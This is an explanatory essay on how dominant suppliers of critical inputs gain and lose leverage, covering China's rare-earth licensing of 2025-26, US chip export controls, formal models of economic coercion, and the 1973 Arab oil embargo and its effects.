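# How Much Leverage a Dominant Supplier Gains in a Technology Race, and How Long It Lasts

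## What it means to control a critical input

A country or company that supplies almost all of a good can hurt its buyers by withholding it. Rare earths, seventeen metallic elements used in magnets, catalysts and electronics, are a recent example. In 2024 China refined about 91 percent of the rare earths that go into magnets, and it makes 94 percent of the permanent magnets common in cars, according to the International Energy Agency's *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025). On 4 April 2025 China's commerce ministry began requiring a government licence for each sale abroad of seven of the elements and of magnets that contain some of them (MOFCOM, *Announcement No.18 of 2025*, 2025). By early June the ministry seemed to have approved about a quarter of the hundreds of applications filed, by the count of a European parts makers' association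 in Fortune's *How China's embrace of rare earth export controls* (2025), and several European production lines and plants had shut. Suzuki stopped building its Swift compact in Japan from 26 May to 6 June (Suresh, *Suzuki Halts Swift Production in Japan as China Restricts Rare Earth Exports*, 2025). Ford idled its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May, and its chief executive still described supply as "hand-to-mouth" in mid-June (Naughton and Miller, *Ford CEO says rare earth supply is 'day to day'*, 2025).

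### Critical inputs, chokepoints and leverage

A critical input is a good that buyers need for important products and cannot quickly replace. An input can be critical whatever its price. The magnets that Ford lacked are used in windscreen wipers, seats and audio systems, and other rare-earth magnets are used in power steering and sensors. A carmaker can't ship a car without steering, however little the magnet costs. How quickly buyers need a replacement depends on their stocks. Fortune reported that many German electronics firms had enough rare earths in June 2025 for a few weeks or months, so a new supplier who could deliver in a year would not have helped in time. If the same firms had held two years' supply of magnets, the disruption would have been an inconvenience.

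The dominant supplier is the country, firm or group of allies that provides most of a critical input. A group counts as one supplier only while its members act together, a condition that matters a lot in some of the most important cases.

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one actor can close because few or no alternatives exist. The word comes from geography, where it describes narrow passages such as the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, extends the idea to factories, payment systems and data cables, but warns against applying it too broadly. A shortage of skilled workers can hold back a whole economy, but it usually has no single point that someone could close. For physical goods, Fuller (2024), in *Technology and Economic Statecraft*, proposes a stricter test that the supplier must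 have leverage over an input the buyer's task cannot continue without.

A large market share doesn't by itself give a supplier control of a critical input. The political scientist Kristin Vekasi distinguishes five kinds of concentration: in deposits, producing countries, firms, a single buyer's trade, and technical know-how. In *Green Technology, National Security, and Raw Materials*, Vekasi argues that a country that buys nearly all of an input from one neighbour is not very exposed if other countries make the same thing. The location of deposits is often the weakest of the five constraints. Rare earths fit this pattern, since China mines about 60 percent of the world's supply but makes 94 percent of rare-earth magnets. Know-how is among the hardest constraints to get around, because building it takes years or decades of spending that politicians struggle to explain to voters.

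Vekasi adds that concentration in one country is less dangerous when many firms there compete. Competing firms reduce the risk from price gouging, strikes and factory fires, but they offer much less protection against government action, because a licence rule like the one of April 2025 binds every exporter in the country at once.

Leverage is the ability to impose a loss on a buyer by withholding an input, whether or not the buyer then gives way. Ford's lost week was a loss regardless of what Washington did next. Evidence that China has leverage is therefore not enough to show that it will get what it wants, though people often infer the second from the first.

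### Coercion and denial

A supplier with leverage can try to win something with it, or try to slow someone down.

Coercion is withholding an input, or threatening to, in order to win a concession. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines economic coercion similarly, as a foreign country applying or threatening a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the Union or a member state adopt, change, drop or refrain from "a particular act". Coercion succeeds if the target does what the supplier wanted. A threat can succeed without being carried out, in which case the supplier loses no sales and nothing appears in the trade statistics, so counting embargoes misses some successful coercion.

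Denial is withholding an input to slow a rival, without asking for a concession. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, gave the plainest official statement of it in September 2022. The United States had previously been content to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in certain technologies, Sullivan said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), but in advanced logic and memory chips it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The export controls that followed within a month aimed to freeze China's advanced chip production, according to *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Beijing could have satisfied that aim only by giving up on advanced chips.

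Denial succeeds if the rival gets the capability later than it would have without the restriction. This is much harder to check than whether a rival made a concession, because nobody observes the world in which the supplier kept selling. A restriction can also spur the rival into an effort it would otherwise have put off. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on international communications infrastructure, and Germany responded to Britain's hold on undersea cables by trying to develop wireless. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) takes this example from the historian Heidi Tworek. The supplier may later lose some of the time it gains in the first years of a ban.

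An embargo can fail as coercion but succeed as denial. If the target refuses to yield and spends five years building its own version, the supplier has won no concession but may have gained up to five years in the race. If the supplier lifts the embargo after six weeks in exchange for a tariff cut, it has won a concession but barely delayed the target. Unlike denial, coercion works only if the buyer believes the supplier's offer to resume supply, because a buyer who expects the ban to last forever has no reason to concede anything.

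A government's stated reasons for a restriction are a poor guide to whether it is using the restriction to coerce. When China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) introduced rare earth controls in April 2025, it cited national security and non-proliferation and made no demand. China announced a second, wider set of controls that October. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China paused the second set after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, and on 9 November 2026 extended the pause to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated over trade. A government that trades a restriction away is by then using it to coerce, whatever its original purpose.

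### Private firms and public authority

"China" and "the United States" are shorthand here, because the refineries, magnet plants and machine builders are mostly companies that became dominant by pursuing profit. Farrell and Newman build their theory on this point, arguing that businesses seeking efficiency and market power concentrate trade and communication in a few hubs and inadvertently give leverage to any state that can control one. To use that leverage, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and laws and agencies that can make the firms comply.

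Their two main cases show that the first requirement isn't enough. SWIFT is a cooperative near Brussels whose messaging system carried payment instructions for some 11,000 financial institutions by 2016. The United States and its allies together had the jurisdiction and the institutions to obtain SWIFT's data and to cut countries off from the system. Much of the internet's traffic and many of its largest companies were also within American reach, and Washington could collect information from them. But it lacked the domestic institutions to order those companies to cut another state out of the network.

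China had both requirements in place for rare earths by 2025. Its Export Control Law allowed the ministry to demand licences, and its customs officers could enforce the demand by questioning any export declaration they doubted and holding the goods until they were satisfied. Vekasi notes that states find it easier to plan and carry out controls on trade than to direct what companies produce, especially where most of the economy is privately owned.

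When the important firms are in several countries, their governments have to coordinate. The United States is in this position in chipmaking because the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light, come only from the Dutch firm ASML. Enforcement is also a problem, even when the law is clear. Almost three years after the 2022 controls, the White House was still calling for "new measures to address gaps in semiconductor manufacturing export controls, coupled with enhanced enforcement" in its AI Action Plan, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025).

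### Technology races

A technology race is a contest in which being earlier is valuable in itself. Most competition is only partly like this. A carmaker that gets its magnets six weeks late loses six weeks of output and then carries on roughly as before. In a race, a competitor delayed by six weeks also faces any irreversible gains the leader made in that time.

Several mechanisms could produce that extra loss. The most obvious is military advantage, since a weapon is of little use if it arrives after the war has ended. Another is the lock-in that Farrell and Newman describe for networks. Once most users have settled on one system, a challenger with a better one still has to persuade many of them to switch together. Sullivan called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" and chips "foundational", which amounts to claiming that leads in these fields compound.

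The value of denying a rival a critical input depends heavily on whether the leader can turn a temporary lead into a permanent advantage, which the length of the delay does not settle. A rival that ends up in the same place three years late loses only three years of use. But if the leader can use those three years to make its advantage permanent, the delay could be worth almost any amount of lost sales.

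### Four stages of catching up

Estimates of a rival's lag vary enormously, often because people are talking about different stages, even when they agree on the facts. In an invented example, Northland makes every machine that can produce a certain kind of sensor. At the start of 2030, it stops selling the machines to Southland, which begins to build its own.

| Stage | What it means | Southland gets there | Years after the cut |
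|---|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | One machine does the job, in the hands of its makers | 2032 | 2 |
| First commercial use | A factory sells sensors made on it | 2036 | 6 |
| Sufficient volume | Enough machines for all of Southland's factories | 2041 | 11 |
| Competitive cost | Factories would choose it even if Northland came back | 2045 | 15 |

In 2030, one newspaper could correctly report that Southland was two years behind, and another that it was fifteen years behind. Catch-up time is the number of years from a restriction, or from the start of a replacement effort, until the buyer has enough of a usable alternative. That point is the third stage, and in this example it comes after eleven years.

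Which stage matters depends on the buyer. Southland's army needs only a few thousand sensors and will pay any price for them, so Northland loses most of its leverage over the army by 2036. Southland's phone makers compete abroad with rivals that have cheaper parts, so the cutoff hurts them until 2045. The table also assumes that Northland's machines stay the same, but real suppliers keep improving theirs. If Northland does too, the machine Southland has mastered by 2045 may only match what Northland was selling in 2030.

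Rare-earth magnets show how far apart the stages can be. Two decades ago China made only about half of the world's sintered permanent magnets, the type common in cars and wind turbines, according to the IEA. Other countries had therefore already passed the first two stages, since they knew how to make the magnets and sold them, but they then lost the volume. New magnet plants opened in the United States and Estonia in 2025, but planned magnet capacity outside China is still notably lower than planned mining and refining, and newly announced mines take about eight years on average to open. The consultancy BMI, quoted in Fortune, says European rare-earth processors struggle to match Chinese prices and lack the scale to supply the continent's carmakers. The controls made this worse by raising costs for potential competitors outside China. After April 2025, some rare earths cost up to six times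 as much in Europe as in China. The opening of a new factory is therefore evidence about the second stage, but it is little guide to when the dependence will end.

### The main episodes

Only a small number of cases show how much leverage control of a critical input gives, and for how long. In 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and embargoed the United States and several other countries for supporting Israel. In 2010, during a territorial dispute, China allegedly stopped rare-earth exports to Japan. In 2025 and 2026 it used export licences to restrict sales of the same group of metals to buyers everywhere. Four older or smaller cases mainly show how quickly buyers can replace a lost supply: Germany's loss of Chilean nitrate in the First World War, America's loss of Asian rubber in the Second, the Soviet chip industry under Western export controls, and South Korea's search for other sources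 after Japan tightened sales of chipmaking chemicals in 2019. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chipmaking machines, chiefly to slow China's chip industry, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023.

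## How a supplier's market share becomes power over buyers

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Two countries trade because both gain from it, and either government can stop the trade. The country that would lose more from a stoppage has more reason to keep the other government happy. Its loss depends on how much it gains from the trade and on how long and painful the search for other suppliers and customers would be.

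A small country might do half of its trade with a large neighbour, while that trade is only 1 percent of the neighbour's total. If the two stopped trading, the small country would have to replace half its trade, but most firms in the large one would barely notice. Hirschman concluded that small countries should avoid relying too much on any one big partner. He also devised a measure of concentration, the ancestor of the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each partner's share. A country scores 1 if it buys everything from one partner and 0.1 if it buys equally from ten.

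The index does not measure how hard each partner would be to replace, so a country that buys all its wheat from one neighbour gets the same score as a country that buys all its jet engines from one.

A big economy doesn't guarantee a country power over its trading partners. Economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions by measuring how much influence a country can gain by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest (Harvard Gazette, *When global trade is about more than money*, 2025).

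### Hubs, and why goods are different

Hirschman wrote mostly about pairs of countries. A hub of the kind Farrell and Newman describe can give a government power even over countries that buy little from it, because those countries' business with each other has to pass through the hub. They call the ability to shut others out of a hub the chokepoint effect, and the ability to watch what passes through it the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else.

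SWIFT, the payment-messaging cooperative, became a hub by accident. Banks built it in the 1970s partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by First National City Bank of New York (later Citibank). In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to widen access, which brought in still more institutions. Each new member made SWIFT more useful to the others, and the alternatives were poor largely because everyone was using it.

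Magnets are different because a carmaker that finds a second supplier can switch without persuading any other carmaker to do the same. This is one reason to accept Fuller's objection that the theory suits information networks better than physical goods. Farrell and Newman concede part of this point. They exclude commodities that have many suppliers and don't need a shared network, and they describe the oil market as too diversified to have a single point of control.

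Dominant suppliers of physical goods can still be very hard to displace, but for other reasons. Large plants may have lower costs than small ones. Fuller also points to suppliers that work so closely with their customers that a rival without such ties is very unlikely to replace them. But Fuller thinks even these ties predict how long a chokepoint will last only in certain industries.

### The most a supplier can demand

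Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, offer a measure of leverage that can be applied to both payments and metals. They define a supplier's power over a buyer as the difference between the buyer's profits with the supplier's inputs and its profits after losing them and making the best use of what else is available.

The gap also limits what the supplier can demand, because a buyer will refuse any demand that costs more than losing the input. A firm that earns 100 a year with the supplier's input and 80 without it would accept a demand that costs it 15, but not one that costs it 25. If a new source raises the 80 to 95, the most the firm will concede falls from 20 to 5. The firm may still buy as much as ever from the old supplier, so trade statistics would show no change.

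Only the buyer's own costs count towards this ceiling. The United States once demanded that European banks stop financing trade between Iran and other countries, an example used in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026). A bank in that position gives up its Iranian business if that is worth less to it than its American business. It has no reason to consider how much Iran's isolation is worth to the United States, so the United States can gain far more than the bank loses. A supplier gives up some of this advantage if it pressures a government instead, according to *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), but the government may be able to influence domestic firms that the supplier can't reach.

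A supplier can demand more from buyers by combining threats. A firm that would give up American chips to keep doing something Washington dislikes might stop if it would also lose access to dollar payments.

When a supplier aims to deny its rival supply, it makes no demand for the gap to limit. The gap then measures how much the denial harms the rival.

### From a share to a price

To estimate the gap, Clayton and colleagues need to know how much of a country's imports of an input come from the supplier, and how easily the country could switch to other foreign sources. They combine the two in an expression for how much dearer the imports become once the supplier withdraws:

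price multiplier = (1 / (1 − w))^(1 / (s − 1))

Here w is the supplier's share of the country's spending on foreign versions of the input, including the share of any allies that join the cut-off. If w is 0.95, then 1 − w is 0.05, and 1 / (1 − w) is 20. The exponent scales that number down or up depending on s, the elasticity of substitution between foreign sources. When s is 6, a 1 percent rise in one source's price relative to another's reduces relative purchases from it by about 6 percent. The exponent is then one fifth, and the fifth root of 20 is 1.82, so imports that do the same job cost 82 percent more.

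The expression follows from a standard way of averaging prices in trade theory. The average price of the imports, raised to the power 1 − s, is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each term is proportional to what buyers spend with that supplier. Removing a supplier with share w leaves a fraction 1 − w of the sum. Converting the smaller sum back into a price gives the multiplier.

This multiplier reflects the worse mix of sources left to buyers, since the calculation assumes that the remaining suppliers charge the same as before. If w reaches 1, the multiplier is infinite because the buyer has no foreign source left for that input.

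Clayton and colleagues set s at 6 for goods and non-financial services and at 1.78 for finance, where good alternatives are harder to find. Those values give the following multipliers.

| Supplier's share of the imports | Goods (s = 6) | Finance (s = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85 percent | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95 percent | 1.82 | 47 |
| 99 percent | 2.51 | 367 |

A supplier that provides half of a country's foreign finance can raise the country's costs by more than a supplier that provides 95 percent of an ordinary good. As s falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, so even a supplier with a small share becomes indispensable.

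The values of s are much less certain than the shares. Economists disagree widely about them, and some recent estimates for goods are as low as 2. At that value, a supplier with 95 percent of the market would multiply the price by 20 instead of 1.82, so a plausible change in s alone changes the result about elevenfold.

### What a second source is worth

The multiplier rises slowly at first, then very steeply as a supplier approaches complete control, so a small second source can remove much of the leverage. If a competitor takes 10 percentage points from a goods supplier with a 95 percent market share, the multiplier falls from 1.82 to 1.46, and the extra cost of a cut-off falls by more than two-fifths. Losing the same 10 points from a 50 percent share would lower the multiplier only from 1.15 to 1.11. In finance, a drop in share from 95 to 85 percent lowers the multiplier from 47 to 11.

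Clayton and colleagues use this result to argue that even small rivals can threaten the dollar, contrary to a view they say is common in Washington. Suppose the United States and its allies supply 90 percent of the foreign financial services a country uses, and China then takes 10 points from them. Cutting the country off from U.S. and allied services would now multiply the price it pays by about 8, down from 19. China does not gain the power that the United States and its allies lose, because losing a supplier with a 10 percent share would raise the price by only about 14 percent. This steep loss of power is also part of why a dominant supplier in the same model can do better by promising restraint, since buyers who fear coercion look for alternatives.

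A buyer with two suppliers may still depend on a single source. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers depend on the same factory, packaging line or memory supplier. A magnet plant in Europe would likewise add little security if it used Chinese metal.

The result is hard to check against a real case. Russia tried to reduce its reliance on Western finance after its invasion of Crimea in 2014, and Clayton and colleagues compare four sets of figures for the American-led coalition's share of Russia's financial imports. The share falls in two sets and hardly changes in a third. In the fourth, which uses Russia's own reports, it falls, recovers and then drops to zero, possibly because Russia stopped reporting. The steepness of the curve is therefore mostly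 a prediction from theory. The prediction is plausible, but it depends on the second source being able to sell a lot more at short notice.

### From one input to a whole economy

A 47-fold increase in the price of foreign finance would not make an economy 47 times poorer, because most countries produce most of their financial services at home and spend only a small part of their money on finance. The full formula accounts for both facts. It also assumes that a domestic service replaces a foreign one less well than another foreign service would.

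Clayton and colleagues give averages across countries for 2019. Finance made up 5 percent of spending. Countries bought 17 percent of their finance from abroad, and 78 percent of those foreign purchases came from the American-led coalition, which includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They bought 21 percent of everything else from abroad, and 54 percent of those foreign purchases came from the coalition.

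If a country with these average shares lost access to the whole coalition, the full formula implies its firms would lose about a sixth of their profits. Finance would account for two-fifths of this loss, although it makes up only a twentieth of spending. The United States acting alone could reduce profits by only about 2.5 percent, and China by about 2 percent. Profits are a fifth of national income in the model, so each loss would be about a fifth as large when measured as a share of national income.

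Washington depends on its allies for much of its financial leverage. The United States alone provides 22 percent of the average country's foreign finance, and with its allies it provides 78 percent. Adding the allies raises that share three and a half times, but it raises the harm they can do through finance more than six times, from 2.5 percent to a sixth.

The figure for China looks too low for a country whose licensing rules stopped production lines across Europe in 2025. The main reason is that the calculation puts all goods and non-financial services into one sector. Suppose a country imports €100 of goods, including €1 of magnets, and one supplier provides all the magnets and a tenth of everything else. Its overall share is about 11 percent, and with s at 6 the multiplier is only 1.02. A reader would conclude from that number that the supplier hardly matters, even though losing its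 magnets could close car plants.

Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that broad sectors can hide inputs such as rare earths. They repeat the calculation with 45 sectors and get broadly similar results, but magnets still don't have their own category. Customs records would allow a finer breakdown, but most countries don't publish equally detailed figures for domestic production, and reliable values of s at that level are hard to find.

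The main calculation also weights each sector by what buyers spend on it, a problem that splitting the data more finely would not fix. Lacking a cheap input can stop production of an expensive product, as Ford found in 2025. Suppose a $40,000 car contains $50 of magnets. If the price of magnets rose to 47 times its current level, the carmaker would pay about $2,300 more per car, which would hurt but might not stop production. If it could not buy magnets at any price, it would lose the sale. The harm would then depend on the value of the car, so the $50 spent on magnets would be almost useless as a measure of it.

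The formula also considers one small country at a time, which can turn to the remaining suppliers without pushing up their prices. But China's rule of April 2025 covered buyers everywhere, and they all had to turn to the same few producers outside China. When a supplier cuts off everyone at once, a rival with 5 or 10 percent of the market gives each buyer much less protection than the formula implies. If the supplier targets only one country, that country can buy from elsewhere, including from countries that still receive the supplier's goods.

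### The first weeks and the later years

Clayton and colleagues estimate losses over the medium run, after buyers have had a chance to rearrange their purchases. They leave the time it takes to build new capacity to future research. In the first weeks of a cut-off, buyers can often change very little. A carmaker has to test a new magnet before using it, and a new supplier may have to build a plant before it can make any. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* lists switching costs, qualification periods, inventories and construction times alongside market share as what determines a chokepoint's strength.

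A very low s could represent the first weeks and a higher one the later years. That would capture some of the change but still treat the switch as smooth. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) instead keeps prices fixed and follows the loss from one industry to the next through the shares in which producers buy their inputs. It criticizes an earlier model for assuming away many of the difficulties of a sudden, large break in trade. Fixed prices are more realistic for a month than for a decade, so the fixed-price estimate may be most useful early in an episode and the other kind later.

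How soon the harm arrives also depends on whether buyers use the input up. A power station burns its fuel and needs more tomorrow, and a carmaker needs new magnets for every new car. Stocks delay the harm. A country with 90 days' worth of fuel can survive a complete cut-off for 90 days, or the loss of a fifth of its supply for 450 days. Once the stock is gone, the country feels the whole loss almost immediately.

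A factory that can no longer buy a machine still has the ones it bought before, so a ban doesn't reduce its output right away. Suppose it has 100 machines, of which two wear out each year, and had planned to buy twelve a year. A year after the ban it has 98 machines instead of 110, and after five years it has 90 instead of 150. Of the 60 missing machines, 50 are expansion that never took place. If the newest machines are also better, the factory is even further behind.

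The supplier can harm the buyer sooner by withholding spare parts, repairs and software updates. A machine that lasts for decades may depend on parts that wear out within months and on engineers who work for the supplier. Whether the owner can keep it running without them varies by machine.

Dallas's *Rethinking Export Controls* compares two Chinese companies under American export controls. Huawei, the telecommunications company, designed its own chips with specialised software. SMIC, a contract chipmaker, relied on foreign equipment, including the deposition machines that lay thin films of material on silicon. American technology accounted for over 90 percent of the market for that software, and American firms had about 90 percent of the market for several types of deposition machine. By market share, the two companies were about equally exposed.

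Software suppliers sell short-term licences and deliver updates over the internet, so they can withdraw their product immediately. In August 2020 the United States barred Huawei from buying chips made anywhere in the world with American technology. Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, within months, partly to save its stock of chips for more important products. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, could keep using the machines it had already installed, and its quarterly revenue roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022.

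The comparison suggests that the machines' durability helped SMIC, but it can't explain all of the difference. Huawei lost finished chips as well as software. SMIC gained state support and Chinese customers who could no longer buy elsewhere, while a worldwide chip shortage raised sales for chipmakers in general. Still, it's hard to see how SMIC could have benefited from any of this if its machines had stopped working on the day of the ban.

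A supplier that wants a concession soon will usually gain more by withholding a fuel or a component than by withholding a machine. The buyer runs short within weeks or months, long before anyone can build a new mine or factory. A buyer that loses access to machines has more time, and it can use earnings from its existing factories to help fund the development of replacements. But its shortfall grows every year until the replacements arrive, so withholding machines suits a supplier that wants to slow a rival and is prepared to wait.

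## Oil in the 1970s: a cut that hurt many buyers, and how they adapted

Oil in 1973 suited a supplier that wanted concessions quickly. Buyers couldn't switch cars and factories to another fuel at short notice, and they used so much oil that storing many months' supply was difficult. Oil provided about half of the world's energy, compared with less than a third now, according to the IMF's *Energy efficiency and fuel diversification help cushion the oil shock* (2026). Western Europe and Japan had shifted from coal to cheap Middle Eastern oil in the 1950s and 1960s. A few governments controlled that oil, and many of them could afford to lose the income for a while. The political scientist Roy Licklider adds in *The Power of Oil* (1988) that Arab producers asked Europe and Japan for fairly little, mostly public statements about a conflict that mattered much less to them than fuel did. Many observers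 expected Europe and Japan to give way.

### The embargo and the output cut

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which had held parts of their territory since 1967. Over the next two weeks oil exporters made several decisions that people often treat as a single "OPEC embargo".

On 16 October OPEC, the Organization of Petroleum Exporting Countries, raised its official price to $5.12 a barrel, up from $2.90 in February. On 17 October the Arab producers, apart from Iraq, agreed to cut their total output by 5 percent, and by another 5 percent every month until Israel met their demands. In the following days they also stopped selling to the United States, and then to the Netherlands, to punish them for supporting Israel. Only this ban on sales to named countries was an embargo. OPEC's non-Arab members, including Iran, Venezuela and Nigeria, joined neither the embargo nor the output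 cut.

The embargo was easy to get around because refiners can usually replace one country's oil with another's. Suppose Saudi Arabia sells 10 barrels a day to the United States and 20 to Italy, and Iran sells 15 to Italy. If Saudi Arabia stops selling to the United States, it can send all 30 of its barrels to Italy. Italy then needs only 5 from Iran, which can sell the other 10 to the United States. Both buyers get as much oil as before. But if Saudi Arabia cuts production from 30 barrels to 20, the two buyers get 35 barrels in total instead of 45, and rerouting tankers can't make up the difference.

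The international oil companies made swaps of this kind in late 1973. Licklider found that the companies spread the shortage so evenly that the Dutch lost no more of their supply than their neighbours did. A retrospective in the magazine of Resources for the Future, a research institute, calls the embargo "a token gesture". Governments were less helpful than the companies. Britain, which the Arab producers had classed as "friendly", refused to send oil to the Netherlands and opposed the companies' efforts to share it out. The Dutch then threatened to stop exporting natural gas, and by the end of November their European partners had become more cooperative.

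In November 1973 the Arab members of OPEC pumped 4.4 million barrels a day less than in September, a drop of about 7.5 percent of world output. That was more than an eighth of OPEC's total output, so the Arab producers had gone well beyond the 5 percent cut they first announced. Iran and others pumped more, but replaced only a small part of the lost oil. The 4.4 million figure may overstate the effect of the decision to cut, because Saudi and Kuwaiti output was unusually high in September and might have fallen somewhat anyway. A Reuters report in Malay Mail (2026) describes a slower build-up, in which the producers took three months to reach the full cut of 4.5 million barrels a day. It puts the total loss up to March 1974 at 530 to 650 million barrels, or about ten days of world production.

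On 1 January 1974 the Gulf producers doubled the official price again, to roughly four times its early 1973 level. Every importer paid the higher price, including the countries the Arab producers had classed as friends.

### What the Arab producers asked for and what they won

The Arab producers wanted Israel to return the land it had captured in 1967 and recognise the "legitimate rights" of the Palestinians, and they wanted a change in the status of Jerusalem. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan could deliver any of this. The producers hoped that Europe and Japan would change their own policies and press Washington, the only government with much influence over Israel.

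Europe responded first. On 6 November the nine governments of the European Community called on Israel to end "the territorial occupation" that had followed the 1967 war, and said that any peace settlement should take account of the Palestinians' legitimate rights. The statement avoided saying whether Israel had to leave all of the territory or only some of it, an awkward question raised by United Nations Resolution 242, on which most governments based their policy. A minister told the House of Lords the next day that the declaration was "firmly based" on that resolution (Hansard (1973)). On 18 November the Arab producers exempted the Community from the cut planned for December, but they kept their embargo on the Netherlands, although the Dutch had signed the statement.

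Japan, which got about 70 percent of its energy from imported oil, issued a similar statement on the same day as the Europeans. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait declared Japan "nonfriendly" the next day. The Arab producers apparently wanted it to break diplomatic and economic ties with Israel, give military aid to the Arab side and press the United States to change its policy. On 22 November Japan went further than the Europeans, saying that Israel should withdraw from all the territory captured in 1967 and that Japan might otherwise "reconsider" its policy towards Israel. Japan never acted on that threat and met none of the four demands in full, but the producers reclassified it as friendly on 25 December.

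Licklider compared five countries that differed in their dependence on Arab oil and in how the producers treated them.

| Country | Treatment by Arab producers | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Embargo | Signed the European statement |
| Britain | "Friendly", with full supply in theory | Refused to share oil with the Dutch |
| Canada | Embargo, then "neutral" from December | Abstained on a UN resolution about the Palestinians that it had opposed a year earlier |
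| Japan | "Nonfriendly", then "friendly" | Threatened to reconsider relations with Israel; promised the Middle East up to $3.3 billion in aid, much of which it apparently never paid |
| United States | Embargo | Negotiated limited Israeli withdrawals |

He concluded that the short-term effect on policy towards the conflict was small or negligible. The Dutch foreign minister had recommended almost the same position in 1972, and Japan had been one of the most pro-Arab industrial countries before the war. The only change that might have gone beyond words was the European governments' refusal to let the United States use their bases to airlift weapons to Israel.

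The American case is harder to judge. Before the war, Washington had put little pressure on Israel to negotiate. Afterwards, Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, spent months arranging troop withdrawals, and Egypt and Israel signed a first agreement on 18 January 1974. According to the U.S. State Department, the promise of a similar settlement between Israel and Syria persuaded the producers to lift the embargo. The embargo may therefore have won them more active American diplomacy. But the embargo began less than two weeks after the war did, and the war alone gave Kissinger good reason to act, since he feared a confrontation with the Soviet Union. Licklider thinks American policy would have been much the same without the embargo, partly because Kissinger dominated policy so completely that officials worried about oil had little say.

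Kissinger told President Nixon that "an oil embargo cannot speed up the preparatory work" for an agreement (Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*). In the same memo, he advised Nixon on how to stop Arab governments from thinking that embargoes work, so his claim is weak evidence that the embargo had no effect.

The producers meanwhile reduced their demands. By 9 December their oil ministers were willing to accept a US-guaranteed timetable for Israeli withdrawal instead of withdrawal itself. In March, according to a report at the time in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, President Sadat of Egypt urged several producers to end or ease the embargo, arguing that Kissinger had shown enough goodwill. Seven Arab countries provisionally lifted it on 18 March 1974, though Libya and Syria dissented. The producers had no timetable, and Israel still held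 most of the land they wanted it to leave.

### Why governments held out

Licklider says a supplier must first keep the product from the target, then do enough economic damage, and finally turn that damage into political trouble for the politicians who set the policy. The oil producers only partly achieved the first two steps and had hardly any success with the third. In all five countries, no major party or leader attacked the government for failing to cope with the crisis. Business groups lobbied for a more pro-Arab policy without much effect, and polls in Britain, Canada and the United States showed little change in attitudes to Israel. None of the governments faced an imminent election.

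Japan came closest to yielding, but its case also shows that a buyer can later take back some of what it concedes in an emergency. The Japanese public was near panic, and cabinet politicians took over decisions that officials normally made. The officials regained control once the producers had reclassified Japan as friendly. Much of the promised aid never arrived, perhaps because the finance ministry worried about the cost.

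All five governments became more sympathetic to the Palestinians over the following decade, but almost none of the Dutch, Canadian and American people Licklider interviewed mentioned fear of another cut-off. He attributes much of the change to the Arab states' new wealth, which made them customers that no exporter wanted to offend. People who took part in these decisions had some reason to deny giving in to threats, so the interviews are weaker evidence than the Dutch recommendation of 1972, which predates the crisis. Klaus Knorr, by contrast, counted the episode among four successful cases of economic coercion, though he doubted that the embargo itself had much to do with it. Licklider's reading fits better when the result is measured against the producers' public demands, because they won very little by coercion despite having a great deal of leverage.

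### How much of the damage came from the cut

The United States entered a recession in November 1973. Its output shrank at an annual rate of about 1.8 percent until early 1975, while prices rose almost 10 percent a year. Economists call this combination stagflation, and many textbooks blame the oil shock for it. The economist James Hamilton has long argued that political events in the Middle East suddenly reduced the supply of oil, which raised its price and helped bring on recessions.

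Barsky and Kilian (2002), in *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?*, argue that much of the causation ran the other way. In their account, loose monetary policy fuelled a worldwide boom in the early 1970s, which pushed up the prices of industrial commodities. The price of oil lagged because producers and oil companies had fixed it in contracts lasting several years. As other prices rose, oil became cheaper in real terms, buyers wanted more of it, and OPEC raised its output from 23 million barrels a day in 1970 to 31 million in 1973. OPEC then abandoned the contracts, raised the price to about what buyers would pay, and sold less. This looks just like a cut in supply, even if producers have only stopped selling extra oil at an artificially low price.

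Several facts support them. Between the early 1970s and January 1974, the price of oil rose no more in total than the prices of other industrial commodities. Arab governments were already considering an embargo in July 1973, three months before the war. They dropped it once the price was high, even though they had not achieved their political aims.

Barsky and Kilian also say that half of the price increase came well before the embargo, which is only loosely true. OPEC adopted the $5.12 price ten days into the war and one day before the Arab producers agreed on their cut. But it had proposed that price to the oil companies on 8 October, and its members had been ready to demand a new agreement since September, so the cut can't have caused this first increase. The two increases were also about equal only in percentage terms, since the January increase was more than twice as large in dollars.

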